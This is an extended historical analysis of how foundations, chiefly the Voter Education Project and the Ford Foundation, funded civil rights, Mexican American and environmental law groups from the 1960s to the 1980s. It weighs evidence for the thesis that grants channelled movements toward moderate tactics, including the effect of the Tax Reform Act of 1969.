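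The VEP's grantees reported about 688,000 new Black voters, more than half the number of Black southerners who had registered in the previous twenty years. This total does not show how many people registered because of the grants, since some would have registered anyway, especially with a presidential election coming in 1964. Kilpatrick cites the journalists Pat Watters and Reese Cleghorn, who concluded that Black registration amounted to almost nothing wherever white people seriously resisted it.

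### Diversion or support

The VEP's grant terms sometimes diverted activists from protest, whether or not that was their purpose. When local leaders in Albany wanted to return to direct action, the VEP suspended SNCC's grant for a few months and resumed it when they went back to registration. It also suspended SCLC's grant over missing reports just as King's organization was beginning its 1963 protests in Birmingham, Alabama, but SCLC went ahead with them. The VEP's tax exemption depended on these reports, and Branton also suspended grants to the NAACP, which was not known for sit-ins. Chin's view that such disputes were never really about paperwork, and that funders use reports to enforce a political strategy, is therefore too strong here. Still, Branton complained that King's jailing in Birmingham had drawn national attention away from Mississippi, which suggests that he saw the protests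 as competition.

The demonstrations continued, though the officials had wanted them to stop. In June 1963 President Kennedy asked civil rights leaders to stop demonstrating while Congress considered his civil rights bill, and they refused. In the ten weeks after he announced the bill, the Justice Department counted nearly 800 demonstrations in almost 200 cities, with about 20,000 arrests. CORE, SCLC and SNCC were all eligible for VEP grants at the time. They might have protested more without the money, but it clearly hadn't stopped them from protesting.

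SNCC also became more confrontational in its registration work. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *A Freedom Summer Sourcebook* records that Moses proposed a new Mississippi project to SNCC's executive committee in September 1963. This became Freedom Summer, which brought about a thousand white students to the state in 1964 on the theory that the federal government would have to respond if they were in danger. White men murdered three of the project's workers in June. The activists also set up the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which challenged the state's official delegation at that year's Democratic convention. Moses made his proposal before Branton cut off COFO, so the loss of the grants cannot be why SNCC escalated.

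Faulkenbury argues that white funders were "vital, committed partners" to the movement and did not co-opt it. He emphasizes the ordinary costs the VEP covered, such as food, car fuel, printing and babysitting for canvassers. The students' record through 1963 supports him. SNCC had chosen Mississippi before it had a grant, and the money helped it stay there and do more of the same work. A pluralist would expect this, and it is poor evidence that funding transformed the movement. The VEP also offered grants to militant and moderate groups alike, so it did not begin by selecting moderates.

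Faulkenbury goes too far when he writes that the southern movement "rose and fell with philanthropic support". COFO ran Freedom Summer, the most ambitious registration campaign of the period, after the VEP had stopped paying for work in Mississippi. By then the VEP was in effect selecting projects by their results, favoring places where registration was easier. This moved money away from the most confrontational work, even though Branton admired the people doing it.

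Tax law probably explains part of this caution. In 1963 Currier, a patron of the VEP, helped create a second fund, the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which did not have the VEP's limits on what it could pay for. Branton directed both funds. The council made small grants to COFO, giving it $5,000 that October for a mock election, in which Black Mississippians showed that they would vote if they could, and another $6,000 in July 1964.

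After 1964, SNCC and the VEP moved further apart. A second VEP, which ran from 1966 to 1969, made grants to local chapters and voters' leagues, and the VEP eventually stopped funding the five groups' national offices. Chin calls this an end run around movement leaders who had become strong enough to disagree with their funder. A local league that relied on one grant was less free to disagree. But Faulkenbury credits the VEP with strengthening this kind of grassroots organizing, and many local leagues had few other sources of money.

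SNCC helped Black residents of Lowndes County, Alabama, start their own political party, with a black panther as its symbol. The VEP, as a tax-exempt, nonpartisan project, could not have paid for that. The party's lead organizer, Stokely Carmichael, became SNCC's chairman in 1966 and made "Black power" its slogan. His predecessor, John Lewis, left SNCC and later became director of the VEP, after Congress had restricted foundation grants for voter registration in 1969.

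## Ford grants to Black and Mexican American groups and the Tax Reform Act, 1967 to 1970

The Ford Foundation was far larger than the foundations that started the Voter Education Project. By the mid-1950s it had more than a billion dollars, four times as much as its nearest rival, but it gave civil rights groups little direct support. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps Ford's records, staff considered race a taboo subject. Between 1965 and 1970, however, grants related to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent of Ford's domestic program spending. Some of Ford's money reached militant groups, and Congress reacted by passing rules that still govern American foundations.

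### Ford under McGeorge Bundy

In 1965 Christopher Edley, a lawyer and Ford's first Black program officer, argued that Ford should help implement the new Civil Rights Act. After visiting the organizations that might receive grants, he reported that none of the more confrontational groups (SCLC, CORE and SNCC) could give the movement steady and capable leadership. He thought Ford might help to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street".

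McGeorge Bundy became Ford's president in 1966, after five years as national security adviser. The journalist Tamar Jacoby writes that he admitted having almost no experience of race relations. In August 1966 he told a National Urban League banquet that full equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic concern. Ford gave the League $600,000 that year for a new headquarters and $1.5 million for housing projects. Through 1970 the League received far more from Ford than any other civil rights group.

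Ford also gave $1 million to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a law group separate from the NAACP, to open an office for the legal rights of the poor. Bundy called the law "a great binding force for civil peace" in the Fund's *One Million Dollar Grant to Assist Poor Given to LDF*. Neither the Fund nor the Urban League had to change its methods to get Ford's money. The Urban League had worked on jobs and housing for half a century, and the Fund's lawyers had won *Brown v. Board of Education*.

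Ford was more ambitious with the militant groups, which it hoped to transform. According to a 1967 strategy paper, Ford's staff wanted to help CORE and SCLC in "fashioning rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", an unusually open statement of such an aim for a funder.

The attempt had little success with SCLC. Ford gave it $230,000, mainly to train ministers, and 150 of them met in Miami for a week in February 1968, while King was planning a Poor People's March on Washington. Bryant George, a Ford program officer who attended, asked King and other leaders about their plans and assured Ford in a separate memo that the march was not on the Miami agenda. He also complained of "extraordinarily poor planning". SCLC went ahead with its Washington campaign that spring, after King's assassination, and received no more program grants from Ford. SNCC never received money from Ford.

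### The Cleveland grant

Ford's grant to the Cleveland chapter of CORE caused much more trouble. The city's Hough neighborhood had rioted in 1966, and CORE had recently become a Black nationalist organization. Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021) quotes Ford's annual report for 1967, which lists $175,000 for a voter registration drive and for training residents to work on education, jobs and police relations. The Rockefeller Archive Center puts the amount at $475,000, which may include later payments.

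The drive took place shortly before a mayoral election in which Carl Stokes, a Black Democrat, was running. Cleveland gained more than 25,000 registered voters, about three quarters of them Black, and the historian Nishani Frazier credits the Ford grant with most of the increase. Stokes won by 1,851 votes and became the first Black mayor of a major American city. The number of newly registered Black voters was roughly ten times his margin, so the drive could easily have decided the election, although some of them would have registered anyway and not all of them voted.

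Ford and CORE agreed on the voter registration grant but had different purposes for it. Bundy defended voter registration as "an alternative to rocks and fire bombs". CORE's national director, Floyd McKissick, said the group meant "to move politically at first", and registering voters for Stokes was its first step.

In *Black Awakening in Capitalist America* (1969), Robert Allen charged that Ford had moved CORE from Black Power to Black capitalism. He thought Ford and other white-run institutions wanted a class of Black managers and business owners who would keep the ghettos calm. CORE's Cleveland project did take up business ownership. In *An Invitation to Cooperate in the Development of a Consortium*, its director, Philip Carter, asked the city, foundations and local companies to help Black residents acquire productive capital. But his consultants included Louis Kelso, who promoted employee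 stock ownership, and a man from the Cooperative League, so he was proposing more than the creation of a few rich Black businessmen.

Allen wrote as a contemporary critic. The historian Karen Ferguson later reached a similar view of Ford's aims from archival research in *Top Down* (2013). The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes her argument that American liberals' critical project was "to domesticate black power". Ferguson thinks the result was a new Black leadership class that left the underlying inequality in place.

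Ford's own papers support Allen's and Ferguson's accounts of its intentions, but they are weaker evidence that the grant changed CORE. McKissick wanted political power for his own reasons, and a nationalist group could come to favor Black ownership without a foundation's help. To show that the grant changed CORE, a historian would need evidence that CORE gave up something it had planned, and the record of the Cleveland grant mostly shows CORE doing what McKissick wanted.

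### Two Mexican American organizations

In 1968 Ford helped start two organizations for Mexican Americans. One, the Southwest Council of La Raza ("the people"), was to support local groups across the region. The activists Herman Gallegos, Julian Samora and Ernesto Galarza founded it. The Council, later known as NCLR, traces its origins partly to an earlier group's request for Ford money and to a study of Mexican Americans that Ford then financed at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to StMU Public History, a project at St. Mary's University in San Antonio, Ford gave the Council $630,000 for its first year to cover its own costs and fund local groups.

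The Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF) opened in San Antonio that August with $2.2 million from Ford to spend over five years. According to SourceWatch's *Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund*, its organizers had asked for less than half that amount, and $250,000 of the grant was for scholarships for Mexican American law students.

By MALDEF's own account, a San Antonio lawyer named Pete Tijerina took the idea to Ford in 1967 with guidance from the director of the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund. But the political scientist Benjamin Márquez (2021), in *MALDEF, the Ford Foundation and the Politics of Patronage*, writes that Ford recruited the lawyers and activists and supervised them as they wrote the proposal and designed the organization. Tijerina may well have had the idea first, but MALDEF was a patron-founded group either way, because Ford paid for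 its start. In 1973 Ford still supplied about half of its budget, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors.

### Ford money and the San Antonio militants

Five young men, including José Ángel Gutiérrez and Willie Velásquez, started the Mexican American Youth Organization (MAYO) in San Antonio in 1967. They admired SNCC and thought older groups such as the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC) were too polite (Garcia 1987, *Mexican American Youth Organization*). They called themselves Chicanos, a name young activists used with pride.

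MAYO's main tactic was the school walkout. Texas funded schools based on attendance, so every absent student cost the district money. Estimates of the number of walkouts MAYO started over two years range from 18 to 39. The students wanted bilingual classes, college preparatory courses and an end to punishment for speaking Spanish.

Gutiérrez and Velásquez also helped create the Mexican American Unity Council, a development agency that worked with neighborhood groups and later invested in local businesses. Zachary Foust, in the Handbook of Texas, writes that they promoted it as a way to get Ford money. Ford funded the Southwest Council, which in turn funded the Unity Council. In 1968 the Unity Council gave $8,500 to MAYO, which used it to hire its first salaried staff member. Militants had set up a respectable organization to attract grants and used some of the money for disruption, the opposite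 of what the channeling thesis would predict.

The Ford money was only part of MAYO's outside support. Many members took paid positions in VISTA, a federal anti-poverty program, and Garcia credits it with helping MAYO grow from one chapter to nearly fifty small ones in a year.

In April 1969 Gutiérrez told a press conference that MAYO would side with those who "resist and eliminate the gringo". Asked what he meant, he said killing was "not our intent, at this moment", and that MAYO aimed to remove an opponent's economic, political or social support. He defined a gringo as a bigoted person or institution, but the public argument was about killing white people.

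Representative Henry B. González of San Antonio attacked MAYO in the House for three days. González was a liberal Democrat who supported civil rights, so Ford could not dismiss him as a segregationist. Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* quotes him as praising Ford's good intentions but saying the foundation had "miscalculated in choosing those who have charge over their grant money". He also criticized the Southwest Council and MALDEF. He had political reasons to object, since MAYO was organizing young people in the district where he was the most powerful politician.

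Within months, Ford backed down on funding MAYO, The Texas Observer (1969) reported in July. It interpreted this as a sign that national foundations had become more cautious because a House bill would have severely restricted their grants for community organizing. Ford still gave the Southwest Council further support that year. According to SNAC's archival guide *Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund*, Ford recommended in 1970 that MALDEF move its main office out of Texas, and MALDEF moved to San Francisco.

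After its Ford money stopped, MAYO turned to elections rather than becoming more militant or collapsing. In December 1969 its convention voted to form a political party, La Raza Unida, and its organizers began registering voters and running candidates. Gutiérrez had proposed a party in late 1967 or early 1968, so MAYO was moving toward an institutional tactic for its own reasons.

Gutiérrez had worked for MALDEF, but when he returned from Army Reserve duty in 1969, it refused to take him back. It paid off his contract after he threatened to sue. He went home to Crystal City, where students were angry that their mostly Mexican American high school allowed only one Mexican American cheerleader a year. He helped turn the dispute into a walkout that won the students' demands. Although nobody had offered him a grant to do so, he also toned down MAYO's usual style, with flag-raising ceremonies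 and the Pledge of Allegiance each morning, because he needed their parents' support.

### Ford and MALDEF's cases

MALDEF is better evidence that a funder changed what a group did. Community leaders asked its lawyers to defend Mexican Americans who had suffered police abuse, especially people involved in protests and labor organizing, and the lawyers took on some of this work. Márquez reports in *Trial by fire* (2018) that this alarmed Ford officials, who had intended MALDEF to expand constitutional rights through major cases, not to defend individuals. The officials told the lawyers to stop, and they did. Márquez describes the activists' demands as irreconcilable with Ford's.

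Defending arrested strikers and bringing test cases both use the courts, so a simple count of tactics would show no change. But getting strikers out of jail helps them strike again, while a test case over school funding does not. By ending the defense work, Ford made disruption riskier for other people without changing MALDEF's own methods very much. Still, Ford was returning MALDEF to the plan on which it had founded the organization, not taming a group that had once been militant.

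Megan Ming Francis told the Niskanen Center, a policy research group, that Márquez's 2003 article on bankrolling the movement was about Ford to some degree co-opting it. In a more cautious 2021 essay, Márquez argues that Ford channeled Mexican American politics by creating and sustaining moderate organizations, which trained new leaders in the habits of the nonprofit world and came to speak for the community. These organizations had no members to answer to. Groups that preferred confrontation had to raise money from poor people.

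But Márquez denies that Ford imposed foreign values on Mexican Americans. LULAC and the American GI Forum, a veterans' group, had long believed in courts, persuasion and gradual entry into mainstream society. Ford gave that view more money, prestige and staying power than its rivals had. Velásquez's career fits this account fairly well. After helping to found MAYO, he started the Southwest Voter Registration Education Project, one of the organizations that Márquez says Ford helped create and sustain.

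### The Tax Reform Act of 1969

Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, had been investigating foundations since 1961. He complained mainly that rich families used them to avoid taxes and keep control of companies. When House hearings on tax reform opened in February 1969, he also attacked Ford for the Cleveland registration drive and for giving about $131,000 in travel grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy. Ford had also drawn controversy by supporting an experiment in community control of schools in Brooklyn that led to a citywide teachers' strike in 1968.

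Ford's staff prepared Bundy with notes on nineteen controversial grants, but this did not help much. Ferguson writes that many people blamed Bundy's defiant testimony for pushing committee members toward strict rules, which became known as the "McGeorge Bundy amendments". A Democratic Congress passed the Act, and President Nixon signed it in December.

Before the Tax Reform Act, foundations, like other charities, could lobby as long as it was not a substantial part of their work. The Act put a penalty tax on any foundation money spent on lobbying, including appeals to the public to press legislators. Foundations could still pay for nonpartisan research, give technical advice when a legislature asked for it in writing, and lobby on matters affecting their own existence or powers. They could also give general support to a charity that did some lobbying, if they did not earmark the money for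 lobbying.

The Tax Reform Act let a foundation fund a voter registration drive only through a nonpartisan organization that worked in at least five states and over more than one election period. That organization could get no more than a quarter of its support from any one foundation. Donors could not restrict their gifts to a particular state or election.

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required a foundation giving to an organization that was not a public charity to look into the recipient beforehand, get a written agreement on how it would use the money, collect reports and inform the IRS. This made small, informal groups less attractive to foundations. MALDEF had lawyers and bookkeepers to handle the paperwork, but MAYO had little more than a president, a treasurer and a bank account.

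Under the Tax Reform Act, a foundation that made a forbidden payment owed 10 percent of it in tax. A manager who knowingly approved the payment owed 2.5 percent personally, up to $5,000. If the foundation did not correct the mistake, mainly by trying to recover the money, it owed a further 100 percent. A manager who refused to agree to the correction owed 50 percent, up to $10,000.

The Tax Reform Act required foundations to pay an annual excise tax of 4 percent on their net investment income. The tax left less money for grants, but it applied equally whether a foundation funded symphony orchestras or sit-ins.

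The Tax Reform Act required a foundation to distribute at least its net income or a set share of its investment assets, whichever was greater. Congress initially set the share at 6 percent and phased it in for existing foundations. It was responding to donors who took a tax deduction and then let the money accumulate. If anything, this rule increased the supply of grants.

In 1967 Ford could lawfully pay one CORE chapter to register voters in Cleveland's Black neighborhoods before one election. Under the registration rule, a foundation that gave $100,000 for the same kind of drive before the city's next open mayoral race, in 1971, would have owed $10,000 in tax, and an officer who knowingly approved the grant would have owed $2,500. If the foundation had done nothing to correct the payment, it would have owed another $100,000. It could instead have given to a group like the Voter Education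 Project, which worked in eleven states, but it could not have required that group to spend the money in Cleveland, or even in Ohio.

### How Congress affected grantees

The Act restricted foundation funding of lobbying and voter registration but still allowed foundations to pay for lawsuits and research. It passed just as Ford was losing interest in militant groups. The Rockefeller Archive Center concludes that the trouble over CORE and SCLC convinced Ford's staff that trying to moderate such groups was not worthwhile. By 1970 they had chosen to concentrate on civil rights litigation, public interest law and minority businesses. By 1976 Ford had spent nearly $31 million on public interest law organizations, including environmental ones.

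Ford largely gave up on transforming militant groups and instead funded groups whose founding plans it liked. Pressure from Congress was only one reason for this. Edley had preferred established organizations in 1965, before anyone in Congress had complained about Cleveland, and Ford made its $1 million grant to the Legal Defense Fund well before the hearings. A 1976 evaluation for Ford also argued that money for test cases tended to achieve more than money for community development, because one case could affect a large group of people.

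Politicians clearly affected which groups Ford would support. Ford backed away from MAYO after González's speeches and the House bill but before the bill became law, so the threat of rules may have been enough. Ford's trustees may have disliked walkouts, but they also had to worry about Congress, which a researcher looking only at MAYO's accounts could miss. When grantees become more cautious to keep their funding, the funder may itself be trying to protect its legal privileges.

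Ford stayed in civil rights despite the pressure and continued to pay for litigation for the next two decades. In his last annual review, for 1978, Bundy wrote that "the troubles of 1969 were not all that bad". He added that Ford had since taken greater pains to avoid "the appearance of hubris", and that the trustees had "gently instructed the president" on this point.

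## Environmental law organizations and other groups founded by their patrons, 1967 to 1991

When Ford turned from militant groups to litigation around 1970, environmental law was only becoming a field. Ford funded three organizations that came to lead it: the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund. Sabin (2015), in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, describes all three as predominantly funded by Ford, but they began differently. EDF had been suing for about three years before it got Ford money. The Sierra Club, an old membership organization, was already in court over Disney's proposed resort in the Sierra Nevada when it set up a separate legal fund. NRDC took its present form because Ford wanted two groups to merge.

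### EDF before and after Yannacone

In 1966 Charles Wurster, a biologist at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, wrote to a Long Island newspaper to attack the county's mosquito control commissioner, who was spraying the insecticide DDT. The letter caught the attention of Victor Yannacone, a lawyer who was already suing officials over DDT, according to The Washington Post (2023). The Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF mourns the passing of co-founder George M. Woodwell* says that they joined other scientists and won an injunction that year. Time's *Sue the Bastards* adds that the court left the question to the state legislature, but that the scientists' testimony had so impressed the mosquito commission that it gave up DDT anyway.

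The group incorporated as EDF in 1967. Yannacone then fought the use of DDT in Michigan and Wisconsin, and both states eventually banned most uses of it. He also sued a Montana paper plant, whose owners installed pollution controls to end the bad publicity. EDF had very little money for this work, and in Sports Illustrated's *All He Wants to Save Is the World* (1969), Yannacone calls his colleagues the "Fund-less Environmental Defenders".

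Yannacone left EDF in 1969. According to Time, he wanted to concentrate on his own practice, but he complained that EDF had forced him out to accommodate Ford. Sabin quotes notes of a meeting at Ford that December, according to which the staff distrusted Yannacone as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled". Sabin also says that Yannacone and EDF disagreed about many other things. That spring, for example, EDF's trustees had declined to sue over some fossil beds in Colorado, and Yannacone had sued on his own. Ford's opinion of him probably contributed to his departure, but he might well have left anyway.

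His successors stopped trying to sue every polluter and picked cases that would set legal precedents. This was the nearest thing to a transformation in EDF's history, but it changed which lawsuits the group brought. EDF had relied on lawsuits from the start. Its most famous campaign, against DDT, also predates Ford's support. EDF petitioned the federal government to act against the pesticide in 1969 and at first failed. The government banned most uses in 1972, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 1973, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) recounts.

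Sabin's description of the groups as predominantly funded by Ford is also weakest for EDF. Time reports that after Yannacone left, EDF was funded mainly by $10 dues from 25,000 supporters, or about $250,000 a year. Philanthropy Roundtable puts Ford's grants to EDF at $994,000 between 1971 and 1977, an average of $142,000 a year.

### Ford arranges a merger

Two groups founded NRDC. The first was a group of New York lawyers who had fought Consolidated Edison's planned power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. According to SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*, they set up an organization and hired John Adams to run it. The second was a group of Yale law students. In November 1968 one of them, Gus Speth, drafted a plan for an environmental legal defense fund, modeled partly on the NAACP's lawyers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

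Both groups had an idea and people to carry it out before Ford was involved. Ford arranged their merger and gave $410,000 to launch the combined organization. Purdy (2018), in *The Long Environmental Justice Movement*, says that by arranging the merger Ford "effectively founded" NRDC, which seems fair if founding means deciding what kind of organization would exist. He counts $3,635,000 in Ford grants to NRDC during the 1970s, compared with $1,079,500 to EDF and $760,000 to the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund.

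Ford was nervous about these grants because Congress was still rewriting the rules for foundations. In the spring of 1969 Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee in charge of the bill, wrote twice to McGeorge Bundy about "allegations" that Ford planned to pay for a "novel approach" to environmental law.

The Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) was a Washington law group that worked on the environment among other issues. The Ford Foundation tried to merge it with a legal aid association. After that plan failed, Ford made CLASP wait more than a year for a grant, until it had added establishment lawyers to its board and proved itself with funding from small foundations. Ford also pressed one of CLASP's founders, Bruce Terris, to leave either the group or his post as head of the local Democratic committee. Terris went into private practice before the first Ford grant arrived.

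Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group focused on federal programs for the poor, complained that big foundations wanted "nice, respectable boards" as a front. She said she would not ask the Ford Foundation for money because she didn't want its conditions. She preferred to raise money from many sources so that no single foundation could cripple her group.

### The tax authority's challenge

In 1970 the IRS refused NRDC a tax exemption for its legal work. On October 9 the agency announced a sixty-day review of all charities that brought suits over environmental, consumer and similar public issues. IRS staff doubted that suing on behalf of the environment was charity in the way that suing for the poor was, and worried that the new firms might serve their donors' private interests or disrupt the courts. Lewis Powell, a future Supreme Court justice who advised the Ford Foundation, had told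 it that the groups would not qualify, so its staff found a retired justice who thought they would.

The groups had powerful supporters. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, had no connection to the foundation, but he telegraphed President Nixon to ask him to reverse the IRS. The heads of Nixon's two new environmental agencies also objected. Boris Bittker, a tax expert at Yale, wrote to the Treasury that the students behind NRDC were showing "devotion to action within the established institutions of our society" when many on campus had given up on those institutions. Bittker was using the channeling argument in NRDC's favor, since he wanted the government to protect the group because it gave angry students something lawful to do.

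The IRS relented on November 12. Environmental Law Reporter's *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971) reprints the agency's eight conditions. A group had to represent a broad public interest and could take fees only under procedures the IRS approved. Each year it had to describe its cases and explain how they would benefit the public. It could not pursue its aims through "a program of disruption of the judicial system" or illegal activity. A board not controlled by the group's employees or litigators had to be responsible for its policies.

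Ford also appointed four eminent lawyers as an advisory committee on public interest law, and they passed judgment on each grantee's board and on the internal committee that reviewed its litigation. Gordon Harrison, who ran Ford's environmental program, said the four helped "tranquilize the doubters", meaning Ford's trustees, regulators and other possible critics. In 1977 Ford's program officers were still warning the law firms that their out-of-town trustees did too little.

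After November 1970, it is hard to say how much of this was Ford's preference, because the IRS also required independent boards. But Ford had been demanding respectable boards from CLASP since 1969, so it probably would have wanted them anyway.

### Gains and costs of going to court

The lawyers won a great deal. NRDC, EDF, CLASP and the Sierra Club's lawyers worked together on litigation that delayed the trans-Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years. The Disney resort never opened. NRDC forced the Environmental Protection Agency to write standards for 65 toxic chemicals and families of chemicals, and EDF pushed it toward stricter limits on vinyl chloride. Anthony Kline of Public Advocates, a California firm that Ford also supported, helped stop freeway projects in nine states within 18 months. He recalled that "you couldn't lose these lawsuits" because federal agencies had been ignoring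 rules that protected poor residents from displacement.

Purdy cites suits like these against the view that corporate lawyers on the review boards restrained the young litigators. The suits show that the boards allowed radical cases, but not which cases the litigators never proposed because they expected a board to refuse, and nobody seems to have counted those. Still, an organization that halts an oil pipeline is not timid, and Adams had some reason to call NRDC's approach "responsible militancy" in the title of a 1971 article.

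Purdy does think that professional advocacy narrowed the movement. It gave ordinary people a part as donors or clients but seldom as active members, and it left out some of the people with the worst surroundings. In 1970 the Black scholar Nathan Hare argued that for many Black Americans, ecology meant crowding, noise, vermin and dangerous jobs as well as dirty air. A 1976 Ford report acknowledged that public interest law firms mostly represented "established and well-informed groups", and apparently treated this as reassuring. Ford had also considered funding Environmental Action, a group that the organizers of the first Earth Day had proposed for advocacy and local organizing, but dropped the plan at a late stage.

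Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarizes Sabin's similar conclusion that Ford wanted an "antagonist of government" that would stay within the legal system. In this account, the lawyers' elite idea of reform limited both their alliances and how radical environmentalism could become.

Relying on courts also made the groups vulnerable to judges. In 1975 the Supreme Court denied the pipeline lawyers any fees for more than 4,000 hours of work, which left groups like theirs more dependent on donors. *Beyond Big Government*, a review of a later book by Sabin, argues that reformers had tied their moral vision so closely to law that they had no good alternative when the courts turned hostile. The problem has since become worse. Lazarus (2025) warns in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one that weakened the 1970 law requiring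 federal agencies to study their projects' environmental effects, could lead to a broader unraveling of environmental protection.

Ford was only partly responsible for this. Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, which chose to rely on publication sales and individual gifts, opened a litigation group in 1972, so lawyers were also going to court without foundation money. Ford cut back its support for public interest law firms in 1979, the date given in the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*. The environmental groups did not then return to more disruptive tactics, because they had never used them. NRDC kept suing, and by 2014 it was raising $129 million a year.

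### A field that one foundation paid for

Environmental groups were part of a larger movement of lawyers who sued on behalf of the public, and Ford supplied most of the money for it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* describes a 1975 survey of 86 public interest law groups, conducted by a council that Ford had created to coordinate them. About 70 percent had started between 1969 and 1974. They reported $61 million from donors over that period, more than half of it from Ford, and they employed 589 salaried lawyers.

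Few foundations have built a field on this scale, although others later used the same approach, for instance to create forest certification. Ford had already started MALDEF in much the same way. But the title of the Philanthropy Roundtable article is an overstatement, because lawyers at the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union had been bringing such cases for decades, and the founders of NRDC and CLASP had drawn up plans before Ford agreed to pay for them. Ford made it possible for several hundred lawyers to build careers on a method that a few organizations already used.

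### Walker's survey

The political scientist Jack Walker found that groups organized around a cause normally started with outside money. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, reports a 1980–81 mail survey of national associations that were open to members and concerned with public policy. He sent questionnaires to 913 groups listed in a Washington directory and got 564 usable replies. He sorted the groups by their members' occupations and classed those that anyone could join as citizen groups.

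| Type of group | Example | Groups | Had outside money to start | Average share of 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Mortgage Bankers Association | 179 | 34% | 89% |
| Mixed | American Hospital Association | 67 | 56% | 74% |
| Nonprofit and government | National Association of Counties | 201 | 60% | 63% |
| Citizen | Common Cause | 117 | 89% | 47% |

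Walker used these figures against Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Olson had reasoned that a large group seeking a shared benefit will form only if it coerces people to join or offers members something that others can't get. Yet half of the citizen groups in the survey had started since 1960, and citizen groups had no means of coercion. Walker also found that only about 15 percent of them offered insurance, and that commissions and personal services brought in about 1 percent of their revenue. The American Association of Retired Persons could be cited in Olson's defense, since it and its sister organization for teachers grew from 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely by selling insurance and travel.

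Walker's answer was that their organizers had found patrons. He agreed with Olson that it is hard to organize people around a shared benefit, but thought Olson had missed a common way of getting around the problem. Walker concluded that the number and mix of interest groups at any time depend largely on which patrons exist and how easily organizers can reach them. Without patrons, he thought, the only groups left would be unstable insurgent ones and the associations of small, close-knit communities and trades. In his 1991 book, *Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, he developed this into an account of different routes to organization. As *Resources and Agendas* (2021) summarizes it, a group's route depends on whether it has a ready-made membership or access to patrons.

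The 89 percent figure includes groups funded by individuals as well as by foundations. Among citizen groups that started after 1945, 68 percent had early gifts from individuals, 39 percent had foundation grants, and many had both. Only 17 percent of the older groups had foundation grants. Groups that started with a foundation's help tended to keep receiving foundation money.

Walker thought patrons rarely supported groups that did not share their general outlook. His best evidence is that 46 percent of the groups that received government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21 percent of the others. He took this as a sign that agencies chose sympathetic groups. But the figures would look the same if groups came to favor government after relying on its grants, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

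He also left out public interest law firms, and his directory could not include groups that had already disbanded. Students for a Democratic Society, the leading student radical organization of the 1960s, got most of its income from United Auto Workers grants. The union stopped paying because the group had become too extreme, and its staff organization then collapsed. If groups without patrons tend to disband early, a survey of surviving groups will overstate the share that began with one, though it will still correctly show that patrons help groups last.

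*Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* reports a survey of people who had founded such groups, and rejects any strong version of Walker's argument. Many groups formed at a patron's urging, but most formed because an independent organizer was determined to start one. A related article, *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), draws on answers from 60 founders and attributes the growth in groups to several causes, including affluence, education, social change and more active patrons. Founders may overstate their own part. But the two surveys also asked about different things, since a person can have the idea for a group and still need someone else's money to open the office, which describes the Yale students quite well.

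### Groups that were not there to be studied

Many researchers test the channeling thesis by checking whether existing groups changed their tactics after they got grants. In such a study, NRDC would count as evidence against the thesis because it sued both before and after its later grants. If the researcher chose the groups in 1968, the study would leave out NRDC, which did not exist yet.

Suppose a movement has ten groups, five that protest and five that sue, and a foundation pays to start ten more that sue. None of the original ten changes its tactics, so a study of them correctly finds that the grants had no effect on them. But the share of the movement's groups that protest has fallen from half to a quarter.

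Checking when each group began and who first paid for it would show the change but miss the groups that never opened because no patron would fund them. Foundations' files on rejected proposals would help identify those groups, though a historian would still have to guess what they would have done with the money.

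## Measuring the effect of grants on the civil rights movement, 1984 to 2003

A study of one funder can show what the funder wanted and what its grantee did next, but not whether money changed the civil rights movement as a whole. In the 1980s, several sociologists tried to find out by comparing yearly figures on protest and income. They asked whether outside money came before or after protest, which groups received it, and whether it helped end the protests.

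They were also testing resource mobilization theory against political process theory. According to McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, political process theory puts more weight on the organizations a group already has and on political changes that make its protests more likely to succeed. Outside money should rise before protest does if it starts movements, but it could come later if Black churches and colleges could start one themselves.

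### Outside money and the radical flank

In a 1982 book, Doug McAdam, who developed political process theory, estimated the outside income of five major civil rights organizations from 1948 to 1970. He concluded that Black churches, colleges and NAACP chapters got the movement going in the 1950s, and that most of the outside money followed its protests. In the late 1960s donors withdrew from SNCC and CORE, which had taken up Black power, and gave more to the NAACP. McAdam thought this helped push the movement toward tactics that elites found acceptable.

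Herbert Haines used similar figures to study the radical flank effect. In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that militants had helped the moderates, though many people believed they had hurt the movement by provoking a white backlash. He reasoned that as the militants grew, moderate groups should have lost outside income if militancy caused a backlash, and gained it if militancy made the moderates look like a better alternative.

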